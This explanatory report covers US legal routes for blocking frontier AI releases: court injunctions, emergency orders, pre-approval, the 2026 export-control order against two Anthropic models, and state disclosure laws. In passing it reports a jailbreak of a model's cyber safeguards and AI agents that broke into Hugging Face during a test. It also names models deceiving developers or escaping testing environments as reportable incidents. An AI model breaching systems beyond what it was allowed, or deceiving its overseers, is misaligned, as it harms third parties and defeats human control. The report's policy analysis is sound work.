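# Government power to block the release of an AI model: court injunctions, judicial review and pre-approval

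## What does it mean to block a model's release, and in what ways can it be done?

A government blocks the release of an AI model when it uses legal power to stop the developer from making the model available outside the company, or to make the developer withdraw it after release. Governments have long held similar powers over medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. In the United States, powers specific to AI models are still proposals.

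As of early December 2026, no US statute written for the purpose lets the government block a release. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). The pending bills on advanced models that the law firm Crowell & Moring reviewed in November, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), were all still proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, went to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cited a report that one of the bill's two authors was reworking it. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported that same week that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas could be included in a final law.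 The government did use an older law in June 2026, when an export-control directive described by the law firm Faegre Drinker led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks, but Congress did not write export-control law to govern the release of AI models.

### What counts as a frontier model

The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters mostly rely on the amount of computing used to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of policy proposals, sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25,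 but would cover only companies whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

A threshold of this sort lets a developer tell in advance which side of it a model will fall on, but it becomes outdated. Anthropic warns that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and the House bill would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

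### What a block can still stop

Bills usually call release "deployment". Under the House bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify or copy. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so an evaluator can examine it for weeks before its release.

Developers offer most commercial models as hosted services. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, stay on computers the developer controls. Users send requests through a website or an API, a channel that lets other software use the model. Since every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can add a filter, cut off a group of customers or switch the model off. A government order issued after release can therefore still restrict or stop access to the model. But it cannot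 take back the answers users already have, and it cannot easily undo distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own hardware and retrain it, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. A government can order the developer to take the weights down and can pursue anyone within its jurisdiction who hosts copies, but it cannot recover copies on private disks or in other countries. Once the weights are public, a block therefore has little effect. Both bills seem designed with this in mind. The U.S. Senate bill expressly counts open-source release as deployment. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, publishing the weights of a model already sold as a service can count as a substantial modification, which requires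 a new safety report.

A law that blocks only a model's release does not stop the developer from using the model internally, and internal use can do harm outside the company. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The breach began in one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model the company had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports. An unreleased model can also do harm if it is stolen, because a thief who copies the weights has what an open-weight release would have given everyone.

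The bills differ on whether they cover models that haven't been released. The Senate bill's ban applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, covers systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might well not cover a repeat of the breach that happened days before the bill. The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the three, since its emergency orders could restrict development and internal use as well as release.

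A block can also be partial. An order can keep a model from some customers, close one channel of access, or apply only until a particular safeguard is in place. The House bill would allow all of these. Such measures are practical for a hosted service but have little effect on published weights, since the developer no longer controls who uses the model or how.

### Four legal designs

A legislature can regulate releases in four basic ways. It can require developers to disclose safety information but leave the decision to release with them. It can let the government seek an injunction, which requires persuading a court to order the developer to stop. It can let an agency official issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately and goes to a court for review afterwards. Or it can require pre-approval, usually through licensing, which makes release unlawful until the government permits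 it.

| Design | If the government does nothing | Who must prove what | Who decides first | When a judge comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer may release | The government must prove that a report is missing or false | The developer | Only if the government sues over the reporting |
| Court injunction | The developer may release | The government must prove the danger to a judge | The judge | Before any block takes effect |
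| Agency emergency order | The developer may release | The agency must find a danger and give reasons; in court, the developer must show that the order is unlawful | The agency | After the order already binds |
| Pre-approval | Release stays unlawful | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The agency | After a refusal, if the developer sues |

American states have opted for disclosure rules. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the California, New York and Illinois measures share a core requirement that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. A developer that honestly reports an alarming test result has complied with such a rule and may release the model. If it doesn't report the result, a court can order it to, which might delay the launch, but only until it reports. Anthropic supports disclosure rules but doesn't think they are enough for the most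 advanced models, and argues that there should also be some way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments.

Anthropic chose the court route for that further power in a draft bill that it was circulating in Congress in October 2026. Under the bill, as described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department who identifies an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department. Officials who agree could not halt the model themselves and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend it. No other federal body could step in. Because the law would bind Anthropic itself, the standard it sets for suspending a model deserves close scrutiny, but Anthropic's stake is not in itself an argument against requiring a judge's approval first.

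The FRONTIER Act follows the agency design. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary determination of imminent danger, and the developer would have to comply while it contested the order. At a hearing inside the department, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. In court, the burden would shift to the developer to show that the final order was unlawful or badly reasoned. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's disclosure rules.

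Some proposals fall between these two. One option in Anthropic's June framework would have the agency sue for any remedy, but in cases of imminent catastrophic risk it could impose a provisional one before a court rules, as with an emergency order. The provisional remedy would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, if no court acts, the order stays in force until it expires or the Secretary withdraws it.

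Under pre-approval, a company may not release a model until the government allows it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes such a regime, based on US regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power, in which companies must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before putting a product on the market. The government could require approval before training, before publication of the weights, or before access through an API. Only a requirement for approval before training would also limit what a developer can do with a new model in-house.

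The label can mislead, however, because a bill may require a government review before release without making approval depend on its outcome. The Senate bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid deployment unless the developer takes part in a federal testing programme and hands over what officials request, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even after a terrible result. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November 2026, goes further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review by the National Security Agency, with a possible 30-day extension, after which release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government misses its deadline,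 the developer may release anyway, which puts the bill closer to an emergency power with a mandatory waiting period than to drug licensing, where a company cannot sell a drug without approval.

### The legal terms

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A party that disobeys risks contempt of court, which can bring fines that accumulate until it complies. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are while a case is under way. In the first days of a dispute, a court can issue an emergency version called a temporary restraining order, sometimes after hearing only one side. In federal court, a one-sided order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time.

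Companies also use these tools against the government. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction that paused the Trump administration's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic had argued that the label was causing it immediate and irreparable harm because business partners were rethinking contracts and federal agencies were removing its model.

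A stay suspends the effect of an order or judgment while a court reviews it. It matters most to a developer under an emergency order, because a lawsuit can take months and the delay may ruin a commercial launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to ask the court for a stay, because filing suit would not bring one automatically.

Courts also ordinarily wait to review an agency's action until it is final, meaning that it ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. The FRONTIER Act would declare the Secretary's first, provisional order not to be final, so the developer could not challenge it in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order followed.

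The last term, standard of review, is how closely the court examines the agency's decision. A judge who hears a request for an injunction weighs the evidence herself. A judge who applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, the usual deferential test for agency decisions, asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and reasoned adequately from it. She may think the agency chose wrongly and still uphold its order, so the outcome of a case can depend on which design the law uses, even when the facts are the same.

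### Model X

Suppose a developer plans to release Model X, a fictional frontier model, on day 30. On day 0, an independent evaluator registered or licensed by the government reports that Model X gives useful help toward a biological weapon once someone defeats its safeguards (the training and filters that normally make it refuse). The evaluator estimates a 2 percent chance of an attack killing more than 50 people within a year, while the developer estimates 0.1 percent.

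The number of deaths is chosen to match the bills. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and by one of several listed routes, such as help with a biological weapon. The definition sets no numerical minimum for the probability, so it is unclear whether 2 percent is enough or 0.1 percent is too little.

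Both sides can accept the evaluator's test result and still give estimates of the chance of an attack that differ twentyfold, because that chance also depends on how many people would try, how many of them would get past the safeguards, and what they would need besides advice. No experiment in the next 30 days will resolve all of these questions. A government that had to prove an attack probable would lose on either estimate, since even the evaluator puts the chance at only 2 percent over the year. If the developer instead had to prove the risk negligible, it would have to rebut the evaluator's estimate.

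The form of release determines how late a ruling can still stop access to the model. If the developer releases Model X as a hosted service on day 30, a government that wins its case on day 45 can still cut off access, though it cannot undo any help someone got from the model on day 31. If the developer publishes the weights on day 30 instead, a ruling on day 45 comes too late to recall them.

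## What can the US government do under existing law?

The US has no law written specifically for AI releases, so the government has to adapt laws that Congress passed for other purposes. In June 2026 it used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, against two models that Anthropic had released commercially three days earlier. Two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back a new model just by asking.

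### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

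Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took this to the Treasury Secretary. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

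At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered foreign customers living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

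In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and very little time to find one. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. A developer that already knew which of its users were US persons could have kept serving them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks. If developers adopt them, a similar order might not affect the American market.

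The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. He did not give the facts behind that finding. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said publicly that the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

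Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its revenue depended on the claim being tested. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, and Commerce did not publish a test of its own in response. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's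 original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Officials had another worry that fits export law better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes concern in the government that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Export controls ordinarily deal with the risk that a foreign company will pass sensitive technology to a rival state. They are much less suited to a flaw in a consumer product's safeguards, because an American could exploit the flaw as easily as a foreigner.

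Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the military-intelligence finding, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could return. They wanted answers by 26 June.

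On that day Lutnick partly relented and allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

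By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company had also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. White House officials had first demanded much more. Lau and colleagues note that the officials had told *WIRED* that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible.

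Lutnick also wrote that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Under the first condition, Anthropic could face a new order even if it kept every commitment.

### How export law reaches a model

The governing statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Exporters normally consult a public list to see which items need a licence for which countries.

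An "is informed" letter lets the bureau tell one company that particular exports now need a licence. The requirement binds immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have typically sent these letters privately to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment and named specific Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter, but it covered every foreign person in the world.

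The export controls on advanced AI models rested on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on such a finding. To defend a worldwide requirement, the government would have to argue that a Chinese or Russian agency could get access through a user anywhere, and that no narrower rule would prevent this.

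The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members pointed out that the same section calls for an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies such a technology, and asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review, because "is informed" letters do not require one. That answer seems adequate for the military-intelligence regulation but does not resolve the question about emerging technology.

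Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An order about exports could therefore bind engineers working in San Francisco, and a company can violate export rules without sending anything abroad.

It is harder to say what a developer exports when a customer in Toronto types a question into a hosted model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The first is the weights, which fit the law best because they are an identifiable piece of technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The second is the model's outputs. A working exploit might count as information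 necessary for using a cyber weapon, but most outputs would not. The third, which Commerce claimed to control, is access to the running model, whatever the customer does with it.

The claim to control access is the most doubtful of the three. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Mayer Brown says industry has widely relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and one chamber cannot decide what an earlier Congress meant. Together, though, they support a serious argument that the order went beyond the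 statute. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued on that ground, while Anthropic complied with the order.

### Why open weights are mostly out of reach

The export regulations exclude published technology and software. Once someone makes information public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website, the rules generally no longer apply to it. The exclusion keeps export officials out of scientific publishing and most open-source software.

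An open-weight release looks like publication in this sense. The first export control on model weights, which the Biden administration wrote in January 2025, covered only unpublished weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Export law is therefore weaker against published weights than against a hosted model.

The timing of Commerce's letter could make some difference. Suppose Commerce sent it to the developer of Model X on day 10, twenty days before the planned release. The weights would still be unpublished and so, in the government's view, subject to control. Officials could argue that uploading them to a public website would be an unlicensed export to every country at once. The developer could answer that uploading them is publication, which takes them outside the regulations. It is unsettled which side would win. The government's legal argument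 would be much weaker by day 31, when the weights would be public.

Commerce could also try to narrow the exclusion by regulation. It did so in 2020 for computer files that let a 3D printer or machine tool produce a gun. Those files stay under export control even when posted online. Unlike a private letter, a similar rule for the weights of certain models would apply to all developers and give them warning. It would also likely face a free-speech challenge.

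### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

In late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted assurance about its safeguards. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

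OpenAI had planned an open launch but released a limited preview instead on 26 June. The company said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it did this at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a report carried by Hiru News. He added that this was not how the company wanted to release models in the long term.

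CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On the night of 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would make the model generally available two days later, and did so. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, and OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The request had delayed general release by 13 days.

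The White House objected to the phrase "green light". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

### Whether this amounts to approval in practice

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration on most issues, argues that officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. It says that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the export controls made every later request an implicit threat.

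Officials' own statements are some of the best evidence for this. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). When a House member asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they skip the voluntary route that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June.

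Legally, though, the White House is right. The June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and no statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to get permission before launching. OpenAI could have lawfully offered GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But it knew that Anthropic had refused a request from the same administration and then lost two products in an evening. That must have influenced OpenAI's decision, but it may not fully explain it. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the order against Anthropic. A company might also agree to a short delay to keep good relations with the government or because it shares the concern.

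The arrangement also lacks the secure approval that makes licensing tolerable to companies. A drug company can sell an approved product until the regulator withdraws approval through a set procedure. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, the approval protected the model for only three days. Officials also treated similar models differently. On 22 June, while both Anthropic models were offline, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported far less political pushback. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so suspicion about its motives was inevitable. But the request to OpenAI days later suggests that capability mattered too.

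In June the administration showed that it has a veto it can use case by case, so "de facto licensing" overstates how regular the system is. The veto is powerful against a hosted model whose developer has foreign customers and staff, as every leading American developer does. It would be much less effective against a company that published its weights before officials took an interest. It also depends on developers continuing to comply with a reading of export law that a court might reject.

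### Other powers the government might try

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence. He can require a company to fill government orders ahead of others, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act is better suited to making a company supply or disclose something than to stopping a release. To stop one, officials would have to argue that they can reserve a model, or the computers that run it, for the government. This would be difficult, because the President may not use the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence. The chips that run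 a model might meet that test, but the model itself could hardly be called scarce, since its developer can copy it at almost no cost. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 comes closer to a power to block a release. If the President declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, he can prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He could forbid a developer to serve foreign customers, and he would not have to show that remote access is an export. The developer would again have trouble telling foreigners from Americans, and might again shut down access for everyone. But the Act does not cover a domestic sale with no foreign interest.

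The Act also has an exception that bars the President from using it to regulate the exchange of informational materials, such as books, films and news, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer would surely argue that a model's answers, and perhaps its published weights, are informational materials. The government would reply that a system that writes working exploits is more like a tool than a book.

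The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices that have no foreign or military connection, so its authority could in principle cover domestic releases and open-weight ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. After an administrative hearing, the Commission can order a company to stop. It can also ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. The Commission has used its unfairness authority to stop a company from using an AI product. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after the Commission accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters.

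Rite Aid's customers had already been harmed. With Model X, the evaluator's 2 percent figure would hardly make an attack "likely". The Commission could argue that a small chance of mass death is itself a substantial injury to the people exposed to it, but it would then have to show that the model's benefits to all its other users do not outweigh that risk. The Commission could more easily argue deception if the developer had advertised that its safeguards reliably block help with weapons, but the developer could probably respond by correcting the advertisement and releasing the model anyway.

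## How do disclosure and voluntary review differ from a power to block?

Officials reportedly learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive before the government acted against the model in June 2026. No federal AI law required Anthropic to tell them. Disclosure laws and voluntary reviews can give officials such information earlier, and sometimes access to the model itself, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

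### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

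California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds and safeguards it uses, and how the results affect its decision to release a model. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a basic report on matters such as the model's intended uses.

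A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks can tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not retaliate.

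California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of the weights or loss of control over a model counts as one only if somebody dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. New York and Illinois use the same definition with a 72-hour deadline. The Hugging Face breach in July apparently injured nobody, so developers might not have to report a similar breach in any of the three states unless it involved that kind of deception.

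Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins. The auditor checks whether the company has met the statute's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The fine alone would rarely make a large developer delay a launch, although the publicity might.

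### The ban that New York dropped

New York came close to giving its attorney general a power to block releases. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through serious crimes an AI model committed on its own. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban could also have reached some internal use, because the bill's definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model for purposes other than development, testing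 or legal compliance.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original text with rules close to California's. It contains no ban on unsafe deployment and no power to seek an injunction, and its maximum penalties are a tenth of the original ones.

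California's SB 53 also followed a bill with a comparable ban on unreasonably risky releases, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), written while the first text of New York's RAISE Act awaited signature, lists that text's deployment ban as a key difference from SB 53. Both states therefore considered letting a court stop an unsafe release but settled for disclosure.

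Under section 1428 of the final New York law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Illinois has a similar rule. The New York statement covers the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The regulator can make rules requiring more information, but the statute gives it no authority to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

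### The June order and the September accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary review. Its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to Lau and colleagues, the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for testing advanced models. The tests concern cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

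The order gave officials until 1 August to design a framework for cooperation. Under it, a developer may ask whether its model is covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government may choose these partners together, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Because the partners get the model before the public does, officials could have more than 30 days before the public release. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

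If the model does badly, officials may share their assessment with the developer, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. They can ask the developer to wait or to limit access, as they did with GPT-5.6, or they can use a separate law, as they did with Fable 5.

A classified threshold also makes it hard for a developer to know in advance what will satisfy the government. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan, complained in June that the approval requirements "change constantly" and are secret "even to the administration itself", according to Lau and colleagues. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in looser review.

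On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord, but probably not against one that openly abandoned its commitments.

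### Disclosure under the FRONTIER Act

Sections 4 and 5 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would be a stricter federal version of the state laws. Section 4 would require developers to have a framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish a transparency report before or at release. The report would include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework. Unlike the state laws, Section 4 would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer that first released a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing the report but would have to send it to the department by the time of that release.

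The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any harm. Theft of weights and loss of control, for example, would count even if nobody was hurt. The post's author, who is not a lawyer, thinks loss of control would cover any model that breaks out of its testing environment. On that reading, a developer would have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face breach.

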